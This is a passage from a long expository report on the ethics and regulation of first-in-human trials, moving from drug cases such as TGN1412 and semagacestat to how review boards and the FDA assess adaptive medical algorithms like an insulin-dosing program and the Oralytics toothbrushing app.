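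The species probably differ in which cells carry the receptor, CD28. In people, it is also found on a kind of memory T cell that can release large amounts of cytokines, but the same cells in the monkeys lack it. *Living in LALA land?*, a 2024 review, adds that the other end of the antibody also has to attach to cells, and that researchers seem to have underestimated this. Laboratory work reported in *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* (2007) reproduced the reaction in human white blood cells by fixing the antibody to a surface. This work indicated that the volunteers' dose was close to the one that stimulates the immune system most, so the 500-fold margin gave them no protection.

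A British expert group under the molecular biologist Gordon Duff provisionally concluded that the animal studies met the formal requirements but did not predict a safe dose, according to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*. For trials of this type, the group advised giving the drug to one person first and waiting for any reaction, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. This precaution would probably have spared five of the six men, even if nobody had understood why the monkeys stayed well.

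### Kimmelman and London's argument

*Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials* (Kimmelman and London, 2011) starts from the fact that every ethical judgement about a first trial rests on a prediction. To judge whether the risks are reasonable, a reviewer has to estimate how likely the product is to harm or help. An estimate that is too optimistic exposes volunteers to burdens for nothing, and one that is too pessimistic keeps a useful treatment from patients.

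In late trials these predictions are fairly good. Large comparisons of new cancer treatments with existing ones find the new treatment better about as often as worse, as one would expect if researchers start such trials when they are uncertain. Nobody had checked early trials as systematically, but only 5% of cancer products that entered human trials eventually received a licence, which suggests that predictions were poor there.

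Kimmelman and London blame two habits. One is accepting weak experiments, which can fail in three ways:

- Internal validity is the degree to which an experiment shows that the treatment caused the result. In one analysis of animal studies, only 12% assigned animals to treatments at random, and in only 14% did the people measuring the outcome not know which animals had been treated.
- Construct validity is the degree to which a test represents the thing it is meant to stand for. AstraZeneca tested its stroke drug NXY-059 on rodents with normal blood pressure, which may have made the drug look better than it was. It later failed in patients.
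- External validity is the degree to which a result holds under other conditions. Of ten drugs meant to protect the brain after a stroke, researchers had tested only two in both rodents and a higher species.

Selective publication makes this worse. In animal studies of stroke, it exaggerated the average benefit by about 30%.

The other habit, which Kimmelman and London call evidential conservatism, is looking only at studies of the product under review. Nearly every product that reaches a review board has promising animal results, because its developers would otherwise have dropped it, so these results do little to separate good candidates from bad ones. Kimmelman and London want reviewers to also look at the reference class, meaning earlier, similar interventions whose record helps predict how a new one will do.

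Their main example is semagacestat, a drug from Eli Lilly that reduced production of amyloid-β, a protein thought to cause Alzheimer's disease. By 2011, eight other drugs aimed at amyloid had been through randomised trials. Seven had not done significantly better than a placebo, and the other was too toxic. Patients who took semagacestat then developed dementia earlier and had more skin cancer than those on a placebo. Lilly had decided to begin trials based on molecular measurements, not on whether the drug improved animals' behaviour.

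There are many ways to choose a reference class. Kimmelman and London joke that a drug could be grouped with stroke drugs or with drugs whose names begin with "n". Their rule is to group drugs that share the same central causal claim, here that lowering amyloid slows dementia. But their eight drugs include atorvastatin, better known for lowering cholesterol, and rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. A reviewer who wanted a more favourable class could reasonably have left both out.

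The run of failed amyloid drugs justified low expectations for semagacestat, but it would not have justified forbidding all further trials. Kimmelman and London had allowed that some variant might succeed, and the FDA has since approved two antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, that clear amyloid from the brain and modestly slow the disease.

In *How Can Institutional Review Boards Best Interpret Preclinical Data?*, Lavery (2011) doubts that the scheme would have prevented the TGN1412 disaster. Reviewers could have asked whether the monkeys' immune systems were similar enough to ours, but nothing in the animal data would have prompted them to ask about memory cells. He calls this a "black swan" problem.

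Earlier antibodies had given a warning. Attarwala notes that three of them, rituximab, muromonab-CD3 and alemtuzumab, had caused similar reactions in small numbers of patients, and that TeGenero's own brochure mentioned the possibility. Even without knowing about memory cells, reviewers could have expected that a drug designed to activate T cells strongly might release cytokines, and they could have insisted on a gap between volunteers.

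### Turning the argument into a procedure

In *Assessing risk/benefit for trials using preclinical evidence*, Kimmelman and Henderson (2016) propose a two-step review. Reviewers first collect all the relevant laboratory and animal studies and judge the size of the effects in light of threats to validity. They then adjust that judgement according to how products in the same reference class, backed by similar evidence, have fared in people.

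Kimmelman and Federico (2017), in *Consider drug efficacy before first-in-human trials*, put much the same idea as three questions. How likely is the drug to prove useful, given the record of related drugs? If it works in people, how likely were these animal results? And if it does not work, how likely were they? These correspond to the terms of Bayes' rule:

odds that the drug works = odds in the reference class × P(results if it works) / P(results if it does not)

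Suppose a useful drug gives good animal results 80% of the time. In careless experiments a useless drug might also look good 40% of the time, and in careful ones only 5%. With these invented figures, the chance that a drug with good animal results really works is:

| | 10% of the reference class work | 50% of the reference class work |
|---|---|---|
| Careless experiments | 18% | 67% |
| Careful experiments | 64% | 94% |

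The 10% column is plausible. For a class with eight failures and no successes, a common rule of thumb gives the next candidate a (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10%, chance of success. A reviewer who reads only that "animal studies were positive" can't tell which of the four cells applies.

Reviewers often lack the information to judge the evidence from animal studies. *Preclinical efficacy studies in investigator brochures* (Wieschowski, Chin and colleagues, 2018) examined 109 of the documents that companies give to ethics boards in Germany. These contained 708 animal studies testing whether a drug works, and fewer than 5% described basic safeguards against bias.

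*Preclinical assessment for translation to humans* (Kimmelman, Bodilly Kane and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed method, PATH. Its users divide the claim that a drug will help into a chain of causes and judge how strong the evidence is for each link. Because this takes a long time, *Ten Questions for Ethics Committees Evaluating the Strength of Evidence* (Hey, Fedyk and Kimmelman) reduces it to ten questions. For each of three links, the committee asks what evidence comes from patients, what comes from models such as animals, and whether the models are a good guide to patients. The tenth question is whether the whole chain has adequate support.

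Their worked example is a trial of nilotinib, a leukaemia drug, for Parkinson's disease. They rated the trial's own protocol as follows:

| Link | Evidence in patients | Evidence in models | Models as a guide to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug acts on its molecular target | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| Acting on the target has the desired effect in the brain | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| That effect improves symptoms | Weak | Weak | Weak |

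The only strong rating came from leukaemia, where the drug clearly acts on its target. The evidence in Parkinson's patients came mainly from 12 people in a study with no placebo group, and they often improve on a placebo. Hey and colleagues still answered yes to the tenth question, but stressed that the clinical evidence was extremely weak.

Six of the nine ratings were weak, yet the final answer was yes. The questions do show where the case for a trial is weak. For instance, Hey and colleagues noted that the protocol gave little reason to think enough of the drug would enter the brain. In the trial, little of it reached the fluid around the brain, and patients did not improve. But the questions include no rule for combining the ratings, so another committee could answer no from the same table. Hey and colleagues also published the example after the trial's results were known, so it illustrates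 how the questions work but does not test them.

There is little evidence that such tools improve decisions. *Translational assessment instruments for preclinical to first-in-human decision-making* (Straccia, Azilagbetor and colleagues, 2026) found 19 of them, including PATH, but few had been compared with later outcomes in people. Reviewers would apparently still welcome the help. *Challenges of Conducting Risk-Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* surveyed 148 chairs of US review boards. Of these, 91% rated their board's risk-benefit analysis of such trials as very good or excellent, yet more than a third did not feel very prepared for key parts of it.

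### Four standards for starting a trial

Better predictions do not settle how good a prediction has to be, and ethicists disagree about that.

The least demanding standard is to require evidence only of safety. Kimmelman and Federico report that regulators in Europe and North America checked a drug's safety before a first trial but did not demand evidence that it might work. Robert Temple, an experienced FDA official, could not recall the agency ever stopping such a trial because it doubted the drug would work. This approach is quick, and it lets the company paying for the trial decide whether the drug's chance of success justifies the investment. Severe accidents are also rare. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) counted two in 3,100 first trials from 2005 onward.

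No trial is perfectly safe, and even a risk as small as that of a blood test has to be justified. Kimmelman and Federico argue that ethics boards often take a regulator's approval as a sign that a drug is promising. But according to *Ethics of Early Clinical Trials of Bio-Artificial Organs*, regulators leave the weighing of risks and benefits to the ethics boards. So it is quite possible that nobody independent of the company examines whether the drug is promising.

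Kimmelman and Federico therefore ask for evidence of promise as well as safety. Their example is a January 2016 trial in France that left one healthy volunteer brain-dead and four others with serious neurological injuries. Bial, the Portuguese company behind the drug, had written a 63-page brochure for investigators and ethics committees, but fewer than two pages covered whether the drug had the intended effect. In one of the two studies presented, a product already on sale relieved pain better than Bial's drug, but Bial left that result out of a summary figure. At least five similar drugs had already failed in people. Bial maintained that nobody could have predicted the injuries. That may be true, but the complaint is that the volunteers took the risk for a drug with little chance of becoming useful.

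The American Society of Clinical Oncology goes further for patients with cancer. Replying to Kimmelman on the society's behalf, Schuchter writes that even the earliest trials must have the potential to provide clinical benefit. This can't be a general rule, because healthy volunteers such as those at Northwick Park have no illness for the drug to treat.

The philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed a different kind of standard, clinical equipoise, in 1987 for trials that compare treatments. Experts must disagree about which treatment is better, and the trial must be likely to settle the disagreement, so that no participant receives care that the profession knows to be worse. In 2010, James Anderson and Kimmelman examined whether this standard could extend to first trials in patients and described the problems as unresolved. The main difficulty is that hardly any expert believes an untried drug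 is already as good as the best existing care.

Kimmelman (2026), in *New oncology trial designs and equipoise*, separates two kinds of disagreement. Before an early trial, experts may disagree about whether a drug deserves further development, although almost none would yet prescribe it. He counts this as equipoise, but not clinical equipoise. His justification is moral efficiency, his term for learning as much as possible for each patient enrolled. If experts already agree that a drug is hopeless, or that it works, researchers learn very little from the patients they enroll.

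The ethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject the whole approach, arguing that equipoise confuses research with treatment. In their view, a doctor has a duty to give a patient the best available care, but an investigator does not have the same duty to a participant. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2026) summarises their criticism.

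The remaining standard justifies a trial by the value of the knowledge it would produce. Kimmelman and London apply it to proposals to transplant fetal tissue into people with early Parkinson's disease. These patients could manage well on ordinary drugs, and none of seven earlier randomised trials of related surgical treatments had succeeded. No trial could go ahead if the transplant had to be competitive with standard care, and promising patients a benefit would mislead them. Researchers would instead have to address an important question, remove avoidable risks, enrol the people who would give up least by joining, and tell them that they will probably not benefit.

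This last standard seems the most honest for a first trial, since it is the only one that covers healthy volunteers without a pretense that they benefit. The danger is that researchers can describe almost anything as valuable knowledge. Evidence that the product might work limits this danger, because researchers learn little from testing a product that almost certainly won't work, unless its failure would settle a question that matters for other products.

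### The cost of waiting

A higher threshold also hurts the patients who stay on existing treatment while researchers gather the extra evidence, though these patients are harder to count. If the FDA had refused in 2008 to rely on a diabetes simulator that produced too few episodes of low blood sugar, trials of the artificial pancreas would have started later, and patients would have spent longer on a treatment that gave them more of these episodes at night.

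Kimmelman and Federico reply that they want reviewers to examine the evidence critically, not to insist that it be strong. Where no good animal model exists, as with many brain diseases, they would accept limited evidence of promise for a fairly harmless drug that meets a great need. They also expect critical review to bring savings later, since more than half of the drugs that reach larger trials fail because they don't work. Kimmelman and London add that a pessimistic forecast need not stop a project. Researchers can run another experiment first, change the design to lower the risk, or go ahead and justify the trial by what they will learn from it.

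That answers the objection to reading existing evidence, which takes little time compared with developing a drug. The answer is less convincing when reviewers ask for new experiments, which can take years. How much delay is reasonable should depend on how bad the current treatment is and whether a mistake in the trial could be corrected.

### The scheme applied to an insulin algorithm

Applying Kimmelman and London's scheme to a learning algorithm extends it beyond what they wrote about. GLUCOSE, the program that recommends hourly insulin doses after heart surgery, is a suitable case because it has been tested on records and by expert panels but not on patients.

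A reviewer assessing internal validity would ask whether GLUCOSE's advantage over the doctors comes from its doses. Doctors did not choose doses at random, so the records resemble an animal study without random assignment. Choosing the best of 200 models by their results on the test patients was also rather like running 200 animal experiments and publishing only the best. The blinded comparison with clinicians has stronger internal validity, but it covered only 20 patients.

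Construct validity concerns whether the tests represent the intended use. On a ward, a glucose reading may arrive late, and a busy nurse may give the dose twenty minutes after the recommendation or not at all, but the tests on records included neither problem. A score based on time in a target range also measures health only indirectly. If the hospital let GLUCOSE keep learning, patients in the second month would receive a different product from the one tested.

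The evidence on external validity is mixed, since GLUCOSE's estimated advantage shrank at other hospitals but did not disappear.

GLUCOSE should be compared with earlier programs based on the same claim, that a program can learn better doses from records of what doctors did. The closest are RL-DITR, which was tested in 16 patients with no comparison group, and the AI Clinician for sepsis, whose estimated benefit was too large to believe. Insulin algorithms for pumps have a good record, but they are less comparable because most of the early ones relied on explicit models of the body, and their users had type 1 diabetes. Epic's sepsis model only makes predictions, but it shows how badly a hospital program can do outside its developer's tests. These examples don't show that GLUCOSE would fail, but they give little reason for confidence.

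Bringing glucose closer to normal does not always improve patients' health. NICE-SUGAR, a trial of about 6,000 intensive care patients published in 2009, found that more patients died when doctors aimed for near-normal glucose than when they allowed higher levels. GLUCOSE aims for a higher and safer range, but the trial is a good reason not to treat better glucose readings as proof of benefit.

Under this scheme, a reviewer could reasonably approve a small trial of a locked version after a silent trial, provided staff confirm every dose and check glucose often. The most likely harm is low blood sugar, which intensive care staff know how to detect and treat. The trial would be justified by the knowledge gained, and patients or their families should not be told that the program is expected to do better than their doctors. An adaptive version would need a separate case because almost no comparable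 programs have been tried, and the resulting lack of recorded failures does not count in its favour.

*Designing Preclinical Studies in Germline Gene Editing* recounts that Kimmelman has also argued for keeping a "modest translational distance" between the earlier experiments and the first trial. If GLUCOSE went straight from records to automatic dosing, in a new hospital, with learning switched on, and patients did badly, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

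### Where software differs from a drug

A drug usually does more harm at higher doses, so researchers can find a dose that is safe in animals, give people a small fraction of it and increase it in steps. TGN1412 showed that the fraction can still be too high, but the method normally works. A policy has no dose to reduce in this way. Developers can begin with few patients or few decisions, an approach usually called staged exposure, but this makes mistakes rarer without making them less severe. If one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, using the algorithm for a tenth of decisions produces a tenth as many dangerous recommendations. Limiting the actions themselves does make mistakes less harmful. For example, GLUCOSE caps insulin at 10 units an hour, which is possible only because the treatment it recommends has a dose.

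Testing software may also put more of the risk on people outside the study. In a drug trial, most of the risk falls on volunteers, who can consent to it. In 2018, Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who had not agreed to be part of the test. In a hospital, an algorithm that raises many false alarms takes nurses away from patients who are not in the study. Some medical products also endanger outsiders, such as live vaccines that can spread from one person to another, so the difference is one of degree. But a review board that weighs only the risks to participants will miss more of the harm from software than from most drugs.

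A drug also stays the same during a trial. After the TGN1412 disaster, regulators tested material from the batch given to the volunteers and ruled out contamination and manufacturing errors. Investigators could test an adaptive algorithm this way only if the developers had saved the exact version that made each decision, along with the data it used.

Consent is harder too, because the product that participants agreed to may no longer exist a few weeks later. Kimmelman's proposal for adaptive cancer trials partly addresses this. He would set thresholds of evidence beforehand, have an independent committee decide when a drug has crossed one, and then ask participants for consent again. It would be unreasonable to ask after every weekly update of an algorithm, but it would make sense to ask if the algorithm gained a new kind of action or no longer needed a doctor's approval. This only works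 for changes that someone can recognise, and a policy may change a lot through small updates that never cross a threshold individually.

Software is clearly safer than a drug in one respect, because developers can switch it off everywhere at once. Nobody could remove TGN1412 from the volunteers' blood. Attarwala recounts that doctors stopped a trial of fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B, when a patient's liver failed in the 13th week, but seven more patients then developed severe liver damage. Five people died, and two survived only after transplants.

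An algorithm stops acting when someone turns it off, but its effects can continue. Insulin keeps working for a while after the last dose, and a patient may still follow advice a chatbot gave the day before. Software can also reach thousands of people in ten minutes, the interval between two volunteers at Northwick Park, so a fault may spread widely before anyone reacts.

Someone also has to notice the harm. In an earlier study, researchers gave fialuridine to 43 patients for two or four weeks and at first saw no sign of liver damage. By the arithmetic for runs with no observed harm, that put the rate of such damage below about 7%, but only for the first few weeks of treatment. An algorithm whose harm took three months to appear would also pass a four-week trial, and switching it off afterwards would protect only the people it had not yet affected.

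## How ethics boards review machine-learning studies

In the United States, researchers who want to test an algorithm on people usually need approval from an institutional review board, which has to follow federal rules. The main set is the Common Rule, which dates from 1991 and was last revised substantially in 2017. It applies to research that federal agencies fund, carry out or regulate. The current text is in *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The rule was not written for learning algorithms, so boards have to work out how its definitions apply to them.

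Two examples help show how this works. One is a phone app that suggests physical activity, like the one whose developers built a simulator from the ADAPT study. The other is a program that recommends insulin doses to doctors on a hospital ward.

### Is it research on human subjects?

The board first decides whether the project is research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A hospital that adjusts an alert only to improve its own wards is generally not doing research, according to the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for boards from a policy centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital. It may be doing research if it intends to apply the lessons more widely, even though the danger to patients could be the same.

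A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher either collects information through intervention or interaction, or uses or generates identifiable private information. Changing someone's surroundings for research counts as an intervention, so the app's users are clearly subjects. The hospital's patients are too, and so are the doctors if the researchers study how they respond to the program's advice. Some cases are less clear, and Teachers College's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence with the IRB* asks whether a study that uses personal information is "about" the people the information came from.

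Information is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out. If developers test the insulin program on old records without names or other identifiers, the patients usually do not count as human subjects, so the board does not need to review the test.

### Exempt, expedited or full review

Some research on human subjects is exempt. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect. The rule's examples include solving puzzles in a noisy room. A trial of the activity app that lasts months is hardly brief, and its wristband step counts would not fit either, because the exemption covers only information from people's spoken or written responses or from audio and video recordings. Another exemption covers many studies of existing records, including some with identifiable health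 information that privacy law already protects.

If the study is not exempt, the board asks whether it involves more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal when both the probability and the size of any harm or discomfort are no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. A minimal-risk study can receive expedited review if it belongs to a category the government has listed. The chair or another experienced member reviews it alone and can approve it, but only the full board can reject it.

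An adaptive algorithm complicates this judgement because the board has to consider what the algorithm might learn to do as well as what it does on the first day. Fixed limits on its actions help a great deal. If the app can never send more than two messages a day, the worst policy it could learn is to send two useless or badly timed messages a day. The insulin program would exceed minimal risk even with a cap on its doses, since a dose below the cap could still cause dangerously low blood sugar in some patients.

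The full board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A majority of the members present must find that the study minimises risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge it may produce. They also check that the researchers will choose participants fairly, obtain consent, protect privacy and, where appropriate, monitor the data for safety.

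The board must recheck studies that need full review at least once a year. Studies eligible for expedited review normally need no annual check, so an app could update every week for a year without the board seeing it again. Researchers must get approval before they change a study, except to remove an immediate hazard. The rule leaves open whether a weekly update counts as a change. The sensible reading is that it counts only if it departs from the update method described in the protocol.

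### When the software is a medical device

Software is generally a medical device if its makers intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. US law exempts some programs that support clinical decisions. According to the MRCT Center's summary, an exempt program must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. The insulin program would probably fail the last condition if a neural network chose the doses without giving reasons a doctor could check. It might also fail the first if it used a continuous glucose sensor. The activity app's status depends largely on whether its makers promise general fitness or treatment of a disease.

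If a study involves a device, the board next considers whether the study poses significant risk. eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* lists four ways to meet this test, all of which require a potential for serious risk to a participant's health, safety or welfare. The device may be an implant, support life, be of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, or present such a risk in some other way. Michigan State University tells its reviewers to consider the proposed use and not the device alone. This matters for software because the same insulin program is harmless in a silent trial, risky when it advises doctors and riskier when it controls a pump.

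If the board agrees that the risk is not significant, the study can go ahead with the board's approval, as long as the sponsor (whoever initiates the study) meets conditions on consent, monitoring and records. If the risk is significant, the sponsor must also apply to the FDA. The study can then start only once the FDA approves it, or 30 days after the agency receives the application if it has not objected.

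| Test | Insulin program run on old records without identifiers | Activity app | Insulin program advising doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it research? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it involve human subjects? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Is it exempt? | The question does not arise | Probably not | No |
| Is the risk minimal? | The question does not arise | Probably | No |
| Is the software a device? | Possibly | Only if its makers make medical claims | Probably |
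| Is the device study of significant risk? | No, since no patient receives a dose | Very unlikely | Probably |

The application to the FDA must report all earlier clinical, animal and laboratory tests. It must also list every relevant publication, favourable or not, and summarise unpublished results. This would make it harder for a company to leave out an awkward comparison, as Bial did in its brochure for the French drug trial. The FDA can refuse a study if it has reason to believe the device is ineffective, but a sponsor with almost no evidence either way gives it no such reason. The rule therefore does not require the evidence of promise that Kimmelman and Federico want.

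The plan must also describe each change that the sponsor expects to make to the device during the study. For an adaptive program, a description of how it updates and what it can never change might meet this requirement. The sponsor normally needs approval before making any other change. If a smaller change is based on the study's findings and leaves the design and basic principles of operation much the same, the sponsor may instead notify the FDA within five working days afterwards. Under this exception, a program that updated weekly would need a notice every week. The regulations treat a change as occurring on the day the sponsor distributes the altered device to investigators, a definition that suits a pump better than software on a server.

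### Three stages of review

Eto, Lifson and Vidal (2025), in *A Novel, Streamlined Approach to the IRB Review*, propose a review process for AI studies that follows the stages of a system's development. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, argue that boards struggle to keep pace with the repeated cycles of AI development, which leads to delays and gaps in risk assessment. They propose matching the review to how mature the system is and how much it could affect people.

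The University of Washington adopted a version in August 2025 for research led by its medical school that enrols its patients or uses its medical data.

| Stage | Typical work | Effect on care | Usual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Building an algorithm and looking for patterns, mostly in existing data | None allowed | Expedited |
| Translation | Testing it on new data, measuring errors and bias, and getting clinicians' comments offline | None allowed | Expedited, generally with advice from an AI expert |
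| Deployment | Studying a tested and validated system in real use | Possible | More likely the full board, generally with advice from an AI expert |

In the first two stages, researchers may not put results in medical records or give them to patients or clinicians for use in care. A silent trial therefore belongs in the translation stage. The board reviews one stage at a time, and researchers must submit a new application or a modification of the existing study for each new stage. This prevents a team from getting approval for a trial on patients before it has any results from the earlier tests.

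Development doesn't always move forward, though. The Toronto team with the kidney model ran a silent trial, found a fault, retrained the model and ran a second silent trial. The guidance doesn't make clear whether such a team would have to go back to discovery or could retrain and retest the model within translation.

The MRCT Center uses the same three stages and compares them to the phases of drug testing, matching discovery to preclinical work and phase 1, translation to phase 2, and deployment to phase 3. This comparison could mislead a board, because phase 1 trials give a drug to people, as the TGN1412 trial did, whereas the first two stages at Washington cannot affect anyone's care. An algorithm entering deployment may therefore never have affected a patient. Deployment also includes both a closely supervised trial in 16 patients and an unsupervised one in thousands, so a board that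 knows only the stage has little idea how much evidence to expect.

An adaptive algorithm fits the scheme worst of all, because researchers can validate only the version that enters deployment.

### What boards should ask about adaptive algorithms

The MRCT Center says a board should ask whether the algorithm will keep learning, how often it will update, what limits apply to its changes, and how the researchers will measure its performance over time. The researchers should have a procedure for checking updates and should agree with the board in advance on what would prompt a new review or a return to an earlier version that performed acceptably. The board should review the study again if the risk to participants has changed. For a system that trains during the study, the MRCT Center also suggests automatic alerts to a human reviewer or several layers of approval for decisions.

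These are the right questions, but a board needs numbers in the answers, because it can't judge a threshold just from knowing that the researchers have set one. Suppose, in an invented example, that 10% of patients on the insulin program normally have an episode of low glucose, and the researchers plan to return to the previous version if four or more of the first 20 patients have one after an update. If the update doubles the risk to 20%, this rule will detect the increase only about 59% of the time. If the update makes no difference, the rule will raise a false alarm 13% of the time, and over eight harmless updates the chance of at least one false alarm is about 68%.

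To return to an earlier version, the researchers must have saved it, and someone must have the authority to restore it quickly. Even then, the old version may do just as badly if performance fell because the patients changed.

### Questions without thresholds

None of these documents gives a number for how much evidence a team needs before the next stage.

| Source | What researchers must show or should be asked | What the board or the FDA must judge |
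|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Risks are as low as sound research allows and reasonable in relation to benefits and knowledge | What is reasonable |
| Device regulations | Earlier tests are "adequate to justify the proposed investigation" | How much is adequate, and how far simulation counts |
| University of Washington | The system is tested and validated, with a plan for validating it for its purpose, patients and setting | How accurate it must be, and on how many patients |
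| MRCT Center | Validation before deployment, error rates, and thresholds set in advance for detecting change | What the thresholds should be |

The last two rows are not independent. The University of Washington based its guidance largely on the paper by Eto and colleagues and on the MRCT Center's framework. Eto, Lifson, and Alex John London all served on the task force that wrote the framework. London's work with Kimmelman on early drug trials dealt with the same problem of judging evidence.

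No single threshold could suit both a reminder and an insulin dose, but each team could propose its own. The kidney model's score of 0.50 in its first silent trial was an obvious failure. If it had scored 0.70, the researchers would have had to decide whether that was good enough after seeing the result, when they had strong reasons to want to continue. A board could require researchers to name the lowest acceptable score when they apply for the translation stage, then check the result against it when they apply for deployment. The current guidance would allow this but does not require it.

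More forms will not solve the problem unless boards also decide how to use the answers. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) asks researchers to explain risks such as bias and invented outputs. The university says the form is meant to get the right information at the start and does not change what reviewers expect.

### Do boards have the expertise?

A board whose members are mostly doctors, social scientists and members of the public may not know what to ask about a simulator or a reward function. The Common Rule lets boards invite outside experts, who can advise but not vote.

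Emory University includes AI experts in the ethics review of only some studies. Huang (2026), one of Emory's AI reviewers, describes the process in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, though the description is not official policy. An expert generally joins the review if participants talk to a chatbot that has no fixed script, if the system influences decisions about diagnosis, treatment or eligibility, or if it can act on its own in ways that could affect participants. An expert may also be needed if researchers will distribute a model trained on identifiable information. Huang sees no need for a separate AI review of a fixed program that outlines brain tumours on old scans, because its mistakes would compromise the study's results but not affect patients.

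This seems a reasonable use of scarce experts, though AI is a broad field. Someone who knows medical imaging well may not be able to judge whether a simulator exaggerates the value of an insulin-dosing policy. The other members also have to understand the advice well enough to vote on it.

There is little published evidence about how well ethics boards review machine-learning protocols. Studies of new review questions tend to measure whether reviewers find them helpful, which is easier than measuring whether participants are safer. Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for evidence of safety, as the survey of board chairs about early drug trials showed.

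### Data studies that no board reviews

Much of the work on a medical algorithm uses records without identifiers, which the Common Rule does not cover. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) reports concern that AI is making it easier to identify the people in these records. The rule requires agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years.

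The University of Washington now interprets "human subject" more broadly, so its board reviews some studies of de-identified data that it previously would not have reviewed. The MRCT Center suggests asking whether data are "linkable" to a person, including by combining several datasets. The FDA's rules can also apply to studies without identifiable data, because the rules depend on whether the software is a device, according to slides from SUNY Downstate.

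The lack of review matters more for privacy than for physical safety. A program that runs on old records can't give anyone the wrong dose, and a board will normally review the first study in which it could. But by then the developers have chosen the data, the reward and the tests. The board can make up for this only if it receives a full account of the development work, including the versions that failed.

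### Harm beyond the participants

Under the Common Rule, boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Eto and colleagues argue that AI shifts risk from individual participants to the larger populations its decisions affect. If so, boards are ignoring a growing share of the risk.

A good argument for the restriction is that a handful of people at one hospital are poorly placed to predict how a technology will change society, and they could use such predictions to block research they dislike. The restriction covers only what happens when people later apply the findings, such as the possibility that hospitals might employ fewer nurses after a successful trial. A board can still examine whether the algorithm treats some groups of participants worse than others.

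The rule is less clear about harm to outsiders during the trial. If false alarms take nurses away from other patients, the restriction does not apply, because the harm is an immediate effect of the study. But the rule's criteria for approval mention only risks to subjects. Researchers must report unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", but a board may then hear about such harm only after it has begun, so a careful board would ask about it beforehand.

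### Consent to an algorithm that will change

Nobody knows exactly what an adaptive algorithm will do to participants. The University of Washington asks researchers to tell participants whether the system is fixed or adaptive, that its outputs may change, what safeguards apply, and whether a person will check the outputs before they influence a decision. Researchers should also consider whether a later change might affect someone's willingness to stay in the study, and if so, whether to ask for consent again.

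Describing the limits of a system's behaviour gives participants more to decide on than a general warning that the system may evolve. They can understand, for example, that an app will send at most two messages a day, choose the times using everyone's responses, and never give medical advice. They then consent to that range of behaviour, and their consent remains valid as long as the algorithm stays within it. This works less well for a chatbot, because its possible answers are much harder to list.

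Huang recommends that researchers distinguish between kinds of change to a model, such as new instructions, new tools or information sources, and further training. A consent form that calls a chatbot "locked" would be misleading if the team can still rewrite the chatbot's instructions.

Withdrawal is also difficult, because some algorithms can't easily be retrained without a participant's data. Developers could usually refit a small reminder algorithm without one person's records, but retraining a large language model for the same purpose may be impractical. The MRCT Center wants participants to understand that researchers can't remove data once an algorithm has learnt from it, which is too strong as a general statement. Huang more sensibly advises teams to explain what they can delete and not to promise retraining unless it is feasible. Even perfect deletion would not undo the messages or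 doses that other participants have already received because of that person's data.

Under the Common Rule, boards can waive consent only if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without the waiver. The FDA (2023) now also allows waivers in certain minimal-risk studies under its own rules. The MRCT Center adds that a board should ask whether the use of AI is a reason to seek consent even when a waiver would be legal. The use of AI usually would be such a reason if the algorithm changes how it treats people.

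### Rule changes under way

The Common Rule and the FDA's rules still differ in places, and a federally funded study that involves a medical device may have to follow both. The FDA proposed a rule in September 2022 to reduce the differences but had not finalized it by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is considering looser rules. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists wider exemptions for some low-risk research and more flexible review of very small protocol changes. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a critical newsletter article, quotes the department's plan to "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities" and reports that it would also redefine undue influence on participants. Blizovsky (2026), writing for the Israeli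 science site Hayadan, notes that HHS accepts that some studies would receive less oversight. As of early October 2026, the department had not published the wording of any new exemption.

The plan might help, because fewer checks on trivial studies could give boards more time for difficult ones. For adaptive algorithms, much depends on how the department defines a very small change. If weekly updates to an insulin program each raised the average dose by 2%, the dose would be about 22% higher after ten weeks, though no single change would have looked large enough to review. A rule that measured changes from the version the board originally approved would catch this cumulative increase.

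## Running a first trial of an algorithm that keeps learning

Few first trials of an adaptive algorithm have been documented as fully as that of Oralytics, the toothbrushing program described earlier. Its developers published the algorithm's design, the simulator they tested it in, many of the faults that occurred and a re-analysis of what the algorithm learnt. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each person received an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing and an app that could send one message each morning and one each evening for 70 days. Some messages told people they had won a gift, and others asked a question or commented on their recent brushing.

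### What the algorithm rewarded and how it chose

Trella and colleagues scored each session by the number of seconds a person brushed, minus the seconds in which they pressed too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The reward was

R = Q − C

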